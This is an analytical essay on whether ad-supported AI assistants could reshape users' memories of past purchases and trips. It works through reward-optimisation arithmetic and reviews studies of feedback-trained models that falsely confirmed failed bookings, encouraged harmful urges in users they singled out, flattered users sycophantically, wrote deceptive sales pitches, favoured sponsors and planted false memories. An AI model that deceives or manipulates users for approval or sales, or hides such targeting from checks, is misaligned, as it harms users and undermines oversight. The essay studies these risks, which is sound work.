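Each company's position on advertising suits its business. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and subscribers, and it can use the absence of advertisements to attract customers. It ran a Super Bowl commercial criticising advertisements in AI products, as Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) recounts. OpenAI serves more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" in October 2024, less than a year and a half before the advertising test began. Anthropic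 could also change its position, and has promised only to explain its reasons if it does.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its promise. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) points out that AI companies need to convince both users and advertisers that their advertising markets are unbiased. In March, OpenAI reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is mildly reassuring about how people feel, but most people would not notice if an answer had changed their memory, so their trust is weak evidence of whether answers do so.

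### Conversations that follow an experience

OpenAI presents advertising mostly as help for people who are still making a decision. In a typical example from i-SCOOP's *How ChatGPT decides which ads you see*, someone planning a trip to Palm Springs is likely to see an ad for Booking.com. But people also talk to assistants after a trip or purchase, and a change in how they remember it can have different effects depending on what they are trying to do.

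A guest writing a review is usually recalling a recent stay, and her mistakes can mislead other people. If she is making a complaint or a return, a rosier memory could cost her a refund, but she is likely to be on her guard and may have a receipt or photographs to check. When she books again, months may have passed, and her memory can affect the decision immediately. A holiday recap, such as an album caption or a summary for friends, seems harmless because she has nothing to decide. She may therefore be less careful about accepting a pleasant detail, which she could still remember when she plans her next holiday.

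OpenAI's rules appear to allow advertisements in all of these conversations, since its listed exclusions don't mention reviews, complaints, returns or recaps. It does exclude sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics, and it shows no advertisements in Temporary Chats, which do not use or update stored memory. A holiday recap that dwells on an illness should fall under the health rule, but one about an empty buffet would not.

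Advertisers may avoid some of these conversations. OpenAI lets certain advertisers list "negative phrases" to keep their advertisements away from unsuitable chats. If its rules allowed a hotel to list words such as "refund", the hotel's advertisements would shift from complaints towards happy recollections. A competitor might want to appear beside the complaints, because a disappointed guest is looking for somewhere else to stay. There seem to be no public figures on how often advertisements appear in these conversations.

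### An advertisement beside a memory and an answer that changes it

Suppose the guest asks ChatGPT in spring what she thought of the hotel last September. It replies that she found the buffet empty, and an advertisement below the reply shows warm bread and coffee on the hotel's terrace. The reply is accurate and the advertisement is labeled, so OpenAI has kept its promise. But the guest has seen post-experience advertising while thinking about the stay, and she may later mistake part of it for her own memory.

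Braun's experiments make this plausible, but they did not test anything like a ChatGPT advertisement, which is a small card below an answer the guest wants to read. She may ignore the card. The accurate answer above it may also protect her memory by reminding her of the empty buffet when she sees the advertisement.

Now suppose ChatGPT shows no advertisement but repeats the error from its own draft and tells her that she enjoyed a generous breakfast. She has more reason to believe this than an advertiser's photograph, because it has no warning label and looks like a report of her own words. If this false memory leads her to book the hotel again, the hotel profits without having paid for an advertisement.

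Answer independence does not prevent this second case. OpenAI promises that advertisers will not influence answers, but this does not guarantee that answers about a user's past will be accurate. OpenAI also says it optimises answers for what is "most helpful to you". A guest who wants a polished review may well find the draft that mentions the generous breakfast more helpful than one with a question about what she actually ate.

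## How a training objective could favour memory shaping without anyone intending it

An assistant could lead a hotel guest to remember a generous breakfast without anyone at OpenAI or the hotel wanting it to. Companies tune assistants with signals from users, such as approving feedback, return visits and purchases. If replies that make people remember experiences more favourably also raise one of these signals, tuning can make such replies more common, even if nobody knows that they affect memory.

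### How a signal changes the replies

A language model can answer the same request in different ways, so when two guests ask for a recap of similar stays, one might get a dry list and the other a warm description. The company then records how each guest responds, which could be a thumbs up within seconds, a return visit the next day or a booking in spring. Reinforcement learning can use these records to score the replies and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If warm descriptions score higher, they gradually replace the dry lists.

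A company can get a similar result by A/B testing whole versions of an assistant. It gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that scores better on the company's metrics. People make the final choice, but they may not know why that version did better.

Researchers call a model's way of replying its policy, written π, which sets the probability of each possible reply *a*. Let *e* be what happened to the user, *m*(*e*, *a*) what she remembers after reading the reply, and *z* everything else that affects her decision, such as the price. If the reward *R* is 1 when she books and 0 when she doesn't, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

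J(π) = E[R(m(e, a), z)]

In this simplified version, the experience affects the reward only through the memory, and no term compares the memory with the experience. A reply that makes the guest remember a better breakfast than she had can get as high a reward as one that reminds her of something she really enjoyed.

Real training combines several rewards, and OpenAI lists correctness among the qualities it considers. But a grader can only check a reply against the available records. In spring, the assistant tells the guest that she liked the breakfast. This matches its stored memory and her published review, so the reply would pass the check unless she had mentioned the empty buffet in an earlier chat.

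### A flattering recap in numbers

To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose an assistant's maker earns $20 each time a past guest books a hotel again. After an accurate recap of their last stay, guests remember their enjoyment as 7 out of 10, and 20% of them book. A flattering recap raises remembered enjoyment by half a point, and each extra point adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a booking.

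| Invented figures | Accurate recap | Flattering recap |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered enjoyment, out of 10 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Guests who book again | 20% | 22% |
| Income per conversation | $4.00 | $4.40 |
| Income from ten million conversations | $40 million | $44 million |

The flattering recap brings in an extra $0.40 per conversation, or $4 million over ten million conversations. This assumes that the extra guests would otherwise have booked nothing.

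An ordinary A/B test could find this difference without anyone measuring memory. With about 6,500 users in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The test would give the same result if the new recap had only reminded guests of things they actually enjoyed, so the company would not learn whether the recap had changed their memories.

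How far training would push the assistant towards flattery depends on what else the training rewards or penalises. If a share *q* of recaps are flattering, the booking rate is 0.20 + 0.02*q*, which is highest when every recap flatters. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, which limits how far a small advantage can change the model. With the most common penalty (KL divergence) at weight β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of a flattering recap by exp(0.02/β). If 10% of recaps were flattering at the start, a weight of 0.1 would raise the share only to 12%, but a weight of 0.01 would raise it to 45%.

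### Training on approval

There seems to be no published experiment that trained an assistant on purchases and then checked what its users remembered. The nearest experiments looked for manipulation or deception instead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

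In one of the study's four settings, the assistant tried to make a booking, but the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

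Users approved of the false confirmation because they gave feedback based on what they believed at the time. A guest who has forgotten the buffet may likewise approve of a pleasant description that she can no longer check. Unlike the booking user, who will probably discover the truth at the airport, she may never learn what the buffet was really like.

In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, and some approved when the model encouraged those urges. When Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2%, the model still learned to recognise them from hints in their background information and encouraged them, while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. An assistant trained on approval might similarly flatter only guests who reward flattery, so a check of its average answers could miss the problem. It is less clear that a chat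 would reveal who is prone to accept false details about the past.

Attempts to prevent the manipulation had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the resulting model steered users away from booking. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

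Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so their results don't measure how often real users would reward manipulation. They found similar behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also much weaker than current assistants. A more capable model might follow rules against deception more reliably, or it might be better at finding what earns approval.

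Companies have since trained assistants on approval from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded a version of Meta AI for replies likely to receive a heart reaction. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the version without this reward.

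That version became more positive and "bubbly" in tone but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues warned that too much weight on hearts could produce repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often for personal writing or at the end of a conversation. A holiday recap fits both descriptions, so this kind of training could plausibly affect it. However, a more cheerful recap is not necessarily less accurate, and Meta's researchers did not test whether the training made the assistant describe users' pasts less accurately.

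The best-documented case of such a problem reaching the public is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

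The GPT-4o update did well in A/B tests, and most other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

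OpenAI also reported that stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This matters for recaps because they draw on the same stored memory. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. Those tests should catch fawning replies, but they might miss a small, plausible error in a recap, such as one about a user's breakfast.

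### Training on return visits

A return visit is harder to learn from than a thumbs up because it comes later and depends on more than one reply. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and did not clearly increase harm compared with one or two steps. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*.

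Researchers trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, including whether they would agree, complain, gain an insight or come back. In simulated conversations, they generated several replies at each turn and kept the one with the highest predicted value. Choosing replies by predicted return visits alone raised a separate estimate of retention by 0.78 percentage points, while using a weighted combination of 26 signals raised it by 1.54 points.

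Predicted return visits barely distinguished between candidate replies. More frequent signals distinguished them much better, and some also correlated with higher retention. Rewarding only the user's agreement with the chatbot raised estimated retention by 1.47 points, or 95% of the gain from the full combination. It also led simulated users to write shorter messages and disclose less.

Zhu and colleagues took this as a warning and did not release the version that rewarded agreement alone. They tested a model trained on the combined signals against the existing chatbot for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. These numbers are close to those in the invented rebooking test, which suggests a company could run such a test without unusual resources.

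The live test is not evidence of manipulation. Users agreed with the new version more often, but they also expressed more insight and positive feeling. The results for agreement alone come from simulated users and a model's predictions, which Zhu and colleagues trust to rank the versions but not to measure how much they differ. The main implication for memory shaping is that a company could reward immediate agreement or appreciation, both of which a flattering recap might earn, and may not need to connect the recap to a booking months later.

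### Training on sales

Winning a sale is an objective closer to the hotel's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches for electronics. Twenty simulated buyers compared two pitches for each product, and the researchers trained each model on the pitch most buyers preferred. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the buyers' comments. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

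One trained model praised the soft, flexible silicone of a watch case, although the product description did not mention silicone. Like the generous breakfast in the draft review, the silicone is an attractive detail that a reader would easily believe.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, as the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 of the 1,024 test products. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Qwen's share rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with one method and 1.27% with the other, but neither method made its pitches much more successful, so the false claims do not seem to have increased its sales.

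El and Zou found a larger effect when they trained Qwen to write popular social media posts. With the second method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. But Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training, so training a model to please an audience did not always make it less truthful.

El and Zou's best evidence from the sales experiment concerns persuasion. After training on simulated buyers, Llama wrote pitches that real people preferred to its earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. They did not test whether false details made the pitches more appealing, or what anyone remembered about a product afterwards.

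### Instructions to promote a sponsor

A company can also instruct its assistant to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a mild instruction to prioritise flights from sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

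The models rarely lied about the flights, but some described the sponsored option much more favourably or left out prices. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a similar tendency in ten open models. It also reports that a request of about thirty tokens from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47. Companies have released newer models since these experiments, so the rates for particular models may be out of date.

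People do follow such recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book, after randomly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did. When the sponsored books were labelled and participants were warned in advance, the chatbot figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

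Outright fabrication was rare here too. The chatbots mostly praised sponsored books, tailored the praise to the reader and gave other books cautious or dull descriptions. An assistant could describe a past stay the same way, dwelling on the terrace and mentioning the buffet only briefly.

These experiments involved choices that people had yet to make, and the model's instructions stated the commercial purpose, so they don't show that training would lead an assistant to reshape memories. But they are some evidence that current models might not reliably refuse if an operator asked for flattering recaps.

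### Reasons to doubt that it would happen

The strongest practical obstacle is noise. In the invented example, suppose one guest receives an accurate recap and another receives a flattering one. There is a 17.6% chance that only the second guest books and a 15.6% chance that only the first does, so comparing one such pair gives almost no evidence about which recap works better. Guests may also wait a year before they travel again. By then they will have had many other conversations, and the company may have replaced the model.

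Han and colleagues found very long-term signals, such as retention, much harder to model than heart reactions. Short-term signals arrive sooner, but they may not favour memory shaping in particular. A guest can give a thumbs up because a recap is well written, funny or accurate. Even if flattering recaps earn more approval, their effect on memory would be incidental, and training would keep it only while it accompanied something users liked.

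Separate advertising systems remove another way that training could favour memory shaping. If answer independence holds and purchase data never influence the model that writes the answers, that model cannot learn from advertising revenue to make past stays sound better than they were.

The separation doesn't cover every signal. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it compares versions of its models using users' feedback, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use, none of which requires an advertiser. The Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing could also learn directly from bookings. If a hotel tuned its agent this way, bookings would reward the same model that discussed a guest's last stay.

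Companies also risk losing users' trust. After Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. In the rebooking example, suppose a user who would have brought in $40 leaves after discovering a false recap. If this happens after one conversation in a hundred, the loss cancels out the extra $0.40 per conversation.

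That risk would discourage a company only if people found out. Fewer than a quarter of the participants who used a persuasive chatbot without being warned noticed any bias, even though they had the evidence in front of them. A short A/B test would also count the extra bookings but miss users who left months later. A company that cares about its long-term reputation could therefore still adopt a recap that damages it.

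Finally, an executive who wanted to increase a sponsor's sales would have little reason to start with customers' memories, because there are easier ways. A discount, a better breakfast or a persuasive recommendation would probably do more than a half-point improvement in memory. In the book experiment, persuasion increased the choice of sponsored books by 39 points, compared with the invented 2 points for rebooking.

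This objection is weaker for an assistant that earns a commission from every seller. Persuasion changed which book people chose, but it did not reliably increase the share who kept a book instead of taking the money. If the same is true of hotels, persuasion would help a sponsor take guests from its rivals without bringing the assistant's maker many new bookings, while a fonder memory of travelling might bring some. Automatic tuning can also combine persuasion with a flattering recap if both raise the recorded signal.

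### Documented cases

These experiments and company accounts include no case of a deployed assistant reshaping users' memories for its maker's gain, and no such case seems to be publicly known. The April 2025 update comes closest, because a reward based on users' approval contributed to behaviour OpenAI did not want. But OpenAI described no effect on what people remembered, and it withdrew the update instead of profiting from it.

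The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because memory shaping would be hard to spot in a company's usual data. OpenAI could identify sycophancy by reading ChatGPT's replies, but to identify a false memory of breakfast it would also need to know what the guest found at the buffet in September and what she remembered in March.

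## What conversations and images made by AI do to memory

In an experiment, researchers can have two facts that OpenAI would lack. They know what happened because they choose what people see, and they can find out what people remember by testing them later. A group at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, has published three such experiments. In one, a chatbot asked leading questions about a crime. In another, a chatbot worked false claims into a discussion of an article. The third used photographs edited with AI. All three follow the usual stages of research on the misinformation effect, with AI creating or delivering the misleading information.

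### A chatbot that questions witnesses

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short computer game, 50 of them were asked no questions. The other 150 answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these five was about a camera in front of the store where the robbers had left their car, but they had come on foot.

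These 150 people were in three equal groups. One group filled in an online form, and another answered the same questions from a chatbot that only asked them in order. The third talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers. When someone agreed that there had been a camera near the car, this chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

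A few minutes later, everyone took a memory test, and 194 of them took it again after a week. The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on a question about one of the five false details.

| Group | False details accepted, same day | False details accepted, one week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
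| Chatbot that also commented | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, people who had talked to the commenting chatbot had over three times as many false memories as people who had not been questioned, and 1.7 times as many as those who had filled in the form. The 36.4% is the share of false details that the commenting chatbot's users accepted, an average of 1.82 of the five per person, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users.

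The chatbot's effect was still present a week later, but the gap between its group and the others had narrowed because the others had more false memories than before. The chatbot group then had 1.8 times as many false memories as the group without questioning and about 1.3 times as many as the form group. The difference from the form group was 0.38 false memories per person, or about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

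The group that was not questioned may have got worse because of the test itself. The first test asked, for example, whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, although none of them did. People who had heard nothing about a tattoo before the test then had a week to confuse the question with the video.

Chan and colleagues also report that people in the commenting chatbot's group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the group without questioning (1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). Part of this difference seems to reflect how many false memories each group had, rather than how confident people were in them. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the average could be 0.475 only if it included people with no false memories as zeros. Confidence in true memories was similar in all four groups.

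Some people may have accepted the false details out of deference. One participant told the commenting chatbot they were not sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo, and the participant later reported seeing it. A person who trusts police records could give that answer without picturing a tattoo. *The misinformation effect* (2026), an online replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues, confirmed that misleading information robustly affects memory reports but attributed part of the effect to such pressure to give the expected answer.

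People took the second test a week later without the chatbot, which is some evidence that they weren't simply deferring to it. But they had already answered the same questions once and may have wanted to be consistent.

### A chatbot that discusses an article

A false claim could do more damage in a conversation than in a text that people only read. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested this with 180 people, who each read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group did nothing further. Two groups read an AI-written summary of their article, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other. The last two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was honest with one group and mixed false claims with true ones for the other.

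*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which people answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and five were false claims. The group with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The group with the misleading summary had slightly more false memories and slightly fewer correct ones than the two groups given honest versions and the group that did nothing, but these differences could be due to chance.

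The paper's abstract states more firmly that the misleading summary increased false memories. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence that a misleading summary is harmless. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned blog post, reports 2.92 times as many false memories after the misleading chatbot as after reading the article alone, which is close to the ratio in the robbery experiment.

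The two experiments differ on confidence. In this one, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot became less sure of their correct memories. This could be nearly as useful to a seller as a false memory. A guest who is no longer certain that the buffet was empty might leave it out of a review and give the hotel another chance.

The test also measured something narrower than memory of an event. People had to say whether a claim came from the article or from the chat, and they had read both as on-screen text in the same session. Someone who believed the chatbot was discussing the article could also have inferred that anything it mentioned was in the article. The hotel guest has an easier task, because seeing an empty buffet and reading about a full one leave different kinds of memory.

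### Edited photographs and videos

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested pictures instead of words. They gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 images, including news photographs, a wedding and views from a trip. Each person then played a computer game for two minutes before seeing a second set. One group saw the same images again. Another saw the images after the researchers had used AI to alter 12 of them, for example by changing an expression, the time of day or the background. The other two groups saw five-second videos that an AI tool had made from either the original or the edited images.

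Everyone then answered questions about the original images, each with a copy of the image in which the researchers had covered the important detail.

| Second set | False memories | Correct memories | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 18.9% | 66.2% | 15.0% |
| Videos of original images | 23.7% | 58.2% | 18.2% |
| Edited images | 31.4% | 53.9% | 14.7% |
| Videos of edited images | 38.7% | 43.8% | 17.5% |

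People who saw the original images again were wrong 18.9% of the time, so the edits account for about 12 percentage points of the errors in the third group and 20 in the fourth. Turning the original images into videos had no clear effect, but doing the same with the edited images clearly reduced correct memories. The researchers do not list the accompanying rise in false memories as significant.

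People who saw videos of edited images were also more confident in their false memories than those who saw the original images twice (5.41 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale). People who saw edited images without the video rated their confidence at 5.03, which was not reliably higher than the rating from those who saw the originals.

Changes to backgrounds, light and weather had the largest relative effect. False memories of these features rose from 9.5% with the original images to 24.8% with edited images and 33.3% with videos of the edited images. The last figure is 3.5 times the first, although the paper describes the increase as 2.2 times. These are also the changes a hotel would be most likely to make to a picture of its terrace, and a phone might make them automatically to a guest's own photograph.

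All the images in the second set were labeled as enhanced, and the edits still produced false memories. But every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether false memories would have been more common without it, and the result isn't a good reason to dismiss labels. The label also didn't identify what had changed.

As in the experiment with the article, people had to distinguish between two similar things they had seen a few minutes apart. They saw each original image for about five seconds, and none of the images came from their own lives.

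The study closest to a real holiday was small and did not test memory. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people in Australia to use AI to edit their own photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier. Most of the edits made the picture fit how the person remembered the moment. One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, but the sky in her photograph was overcast, so she added sunshine.

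Another woman had a photograph from a trip in which she wore a friend's hat because the two had swapped. She had the AI replace it with her own hat, then worried that if the edited version stayed on her phone, she might eventually forget the swap. When she removed a crowd from a different picture, the edit also removed a pier that she had relied on to remember where she had been.

Eight of the 12 people feared that convincing edits could change their memories, and one said hers already felt altered. All 12 said that editing had brought back details or associations. Wu and colleagues did not test these memories, so they could not tell which recovered details were true. The woman who added the sunshine may have corrected a misleading photograph, but if she had remembered the heat wrongly, she now has a picture that supports her mistake.

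### What a conversation adds to an advertisement

A printed hotel advertisement is the same for every guest and cannot respond to what they remember. A conversation can differ from it in at least five ways that might affect memory, but experiments have tested some of these much better than others.

The best-supported technique is asking a question that takes something for granted. In the robbery experiment, people who only filled in the form accepted twice as many false details as people who answered no questions. The form used no AI and never stated that there had been a car, but its question about a camera assumed there was one. A person trying to remember the camera has to imagine the scene, which now includes the car. According to the blog post about the article experiment, the misleading chatbot did something similar. It mentioned a rumour that government security grants for small shops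 were a cover for surveillance, then asked for the participant's opinion on balancing security and privacy.

An assistant could do this without being told to mislead. If it asks the guest whether she wants another hotel with such a generous breakfast, she will probably think about the next hotel and not question whether the last one's breakfast was generous.

Agreement with the user's answers probably adds to the effect. The chatbot that only asked questions did not produce reliably more false memories than the form, so a chat window by itself seems to make little difference. When the chatbot also commented, the share of false details that people accepted rose from 26.8% to 36.4%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. Chan and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which confirming feedback strengthened people's false memories and made them more confident.

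But besides agreeing, the comments repeated the false detail and often embellished it. People who had doubts were sometimes told that the evidence was against them. The experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from these other effects, so it is not a test of ordinary sycophancy.

Agreement alone also doesn't favour the seller. If the guest tells a sycophantic assistant that the buffet was empty, it will probably sympathise, and she may remember the buffet as even worse than it was. Agreement helps the hotel only if something else, such as a leading question or a stock phrase in a draft, has already introduced the idea that breakfast was generous and she hasn't corrected it.

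Repetition makes a detail easier to remember. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) reports a test in which 201 people read passages and then picked out the true statements. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points when a passage made its points twice instead of once. The repeated facts were correct, but repetition could also make false details easier to remember.

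Advertisers usually repeat a message in the same words, while an assistant is more likely to vary both the words and the setting. Chan and colleagues suggest that changing the setting may make it harder for people to work out where a repeated suggestion came from.

There is much less evidence about tailoring suggestions to the person. Chan and colleagues mention tailoring as a possible reason for their results, but their chatbot had no information about participants except their answers. None of the three MIT experiments compared a personal suggestion with a general one. The best evidence comes from older studies of implanted childhood memories, where the most effective method included true details from each participant's life. Researchers had to get those details from relatives, whereas an assistant with stored memory may already have them.

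### Retelling an event to a chatbot

The fifth difference is that people in a conversation describe the event in their own words. Retelling usually helps memory. In Dando and Adam (2025), *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, 90 people witnessed a staged or filmed event. Ten minutes later, a third of them gave a short account to a person, and another third gave one to ChatCharlie, a chatbot that asks simple, neutral questions and records the answers. All 90 gave a full interview about the event a week after it.

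| First account | Correct details a week later | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 85.2% |

People who had talked to ChatCharlie remembered nearly 50% more correct details than people who had given no early account, without a clear increase in errors. The paper's text describes fewer invented details after an early account, but its table shows the fewest in the group that gave no early account. This inconsistency doesn't matter much because the improvement in correct details is so large.

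An honest assistant could therefore protect the hotel guest's memory by asking her, on the day she checked out, what breakfast had been like, and adding nothing of its own. She would then be more likely to remember in spring that the buffet had been empty. ChatCharlie and the misleading police chatbot both questioned people within minutes of their seeing an event, and the effect on memory depended on what the chatbot added to the conversation.

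Retelling could also strengthen a mistake. If the draft wrongly describes breakfast as generous and the guest repeats this, the guest is practising the mistake. This is a reasonable inference from Dando and Adam's result, but they did not test it.

People who write with an assistant also have to remember which parts were theirs. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which people came up with ideas and developed them, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. In a second session, they made mistakes about which ideas and texts they had produced alone. A guest who writes a review with an assistant could similarly mistake the assistant's phrase for her own observation, and would then have no reason to doubt it.

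*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to the draft review. In the study, 28 people watched a 36-second security video of a confusing incident in a convenience store, then wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used it however they liked, and some submitted a statement that it had written entirely. For the other 15, the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to follow a police protocol and ask open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, never whether it was red.

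An hour later, both groups answered about 24 of 50 questions correctly. Someone guessing "yes" or "no" on every question would get about 25 right, so the test was probably too hard to detect any effect of the protocol.

Participants who had used GPT-4 freely did judge the intruder in the video more harshly. If this result is real, an assistant's wording can change what people think of an event without changing how many facts they remember. But this was the only one of four such measures that differed between the groups (p = 0.043), and Zhou and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI.

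Ordinary chatbot use may often have no particular effect on memory. In *Chatbot Memory*, people answered essay questions with help from either a chatbot or ordinary web pages, and later remembered the material about equally well. The chatbot users found the work less demanding. But the participants were learning facts, so they had no experience of their own for the chatbot to distort.

### From a robbery video to a hotel breakfast

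In the MIT experiments, researchers planned the false details that people received. The results are therefore evidence of what can happen after an AI system introduces a false detail, but not of how often an ordinary assistant would introduce one. The overall risk depends on both how often false details appear and how much each one affects memory. Suppose one holiday recap in 20 contained a false, flattering detail, and each such detail raised the chance of a false memory by 16 percentage points, the difference after a week between people who used the commenting chatbot and people who were not questioned. About eight users in 1,000 would then have a false memory because of their recap. The risk to any one user would be small, but ten million recaps would produce about 80,000 false memories.

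The 16 points could be much too high or too low for a hotel stay. A guest spends days with the hotel's sounds and smells and her own annoyance, so she will remember it better than a stranger's robbery on silent video, and she may also have photographs. But people in the experiments took their tests within minutes or after a week, while she may not think about the breakfast for six months. By then she may have forgotten enough for an assistant's description to supply the missing details.

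The robbery experiment also differed in using neutral details, such as a car and a tattoo, so it doesn't show whether people accept pleasant errors more readily than neutral ones. They might, since most people would like to think they chose a good hotel, but they might equally resist a pleasant error about something that made them angry.

Authority probably made the chatbots more persuasive. The police chatbot cited records that participants could not check. A travel assistant generally lacks that authority, but it can cite the guest's own published review.

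Nothing was for sale in any of these studies, no participant rated a product or decided whether to go back to a place, and no company gained from the mistakes. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues used a chatbot with something to sell but did not test memory, while the basket experiment by Hellenthal and colleagues tested memory of products but used no AI. No published experiment appears to have had an assistant talk with people about a product they had used or a trip they had taken, and then compared their memories with a record from the time.

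The three main experiments also come from one overlapping group of researchers, and no other group seems to have published a direct replication of any of them. The 2026 replication of the older misinformation research makes the general effect more credible, but not the size of the difference between a chatbot and a form. The chatbots ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. A newer model might refuse an instruction to mislead a witness, or might mislead the witness more effectively.

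## How an assistant's records and reminders select what is remembered

An assistant might change what a hotel guest remembers by telling her only true things, unlike the MIT researchers, who changed people's memories by giving them false details. Suppose that on her September trip she spent two afternoons on the beach and one evening at the reception desk, arguing for a refund on a boat excursion the hotel had cancelled, and that she told her assistant about both. In spring she asks it for a recap, and it describes the beach accurately but leaves out the refund dispute. This resembles Leung's model, in which a seller makes favourable memories easier to recall without altering them, except that here the assistant's software makes the selection, possibly without anyone having planned it.

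### From a chat to a recap

Products differ in how they store and use what people tell them, but most go through some version of four steps. An assistant could leave out the refund dispute at any of them.

| Step | What the software does | How the dispute could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Saves a note after some messages and not after others | The dispute looks like a passing matter, while a love of beaches looks like a lasting preference |
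| Summarising | Condenses notes and old chats into a shorter profile | "Two good beach days and a row about a refund" becomes "enjoyed the trip" |
| Retrieving | Finds the stored text that best matches a new request | A request about the seaside matches "beach" better than "refund" |
| Showing | Writes a reply from the text it has found | A row sits awkwardly in a cheerful recap |
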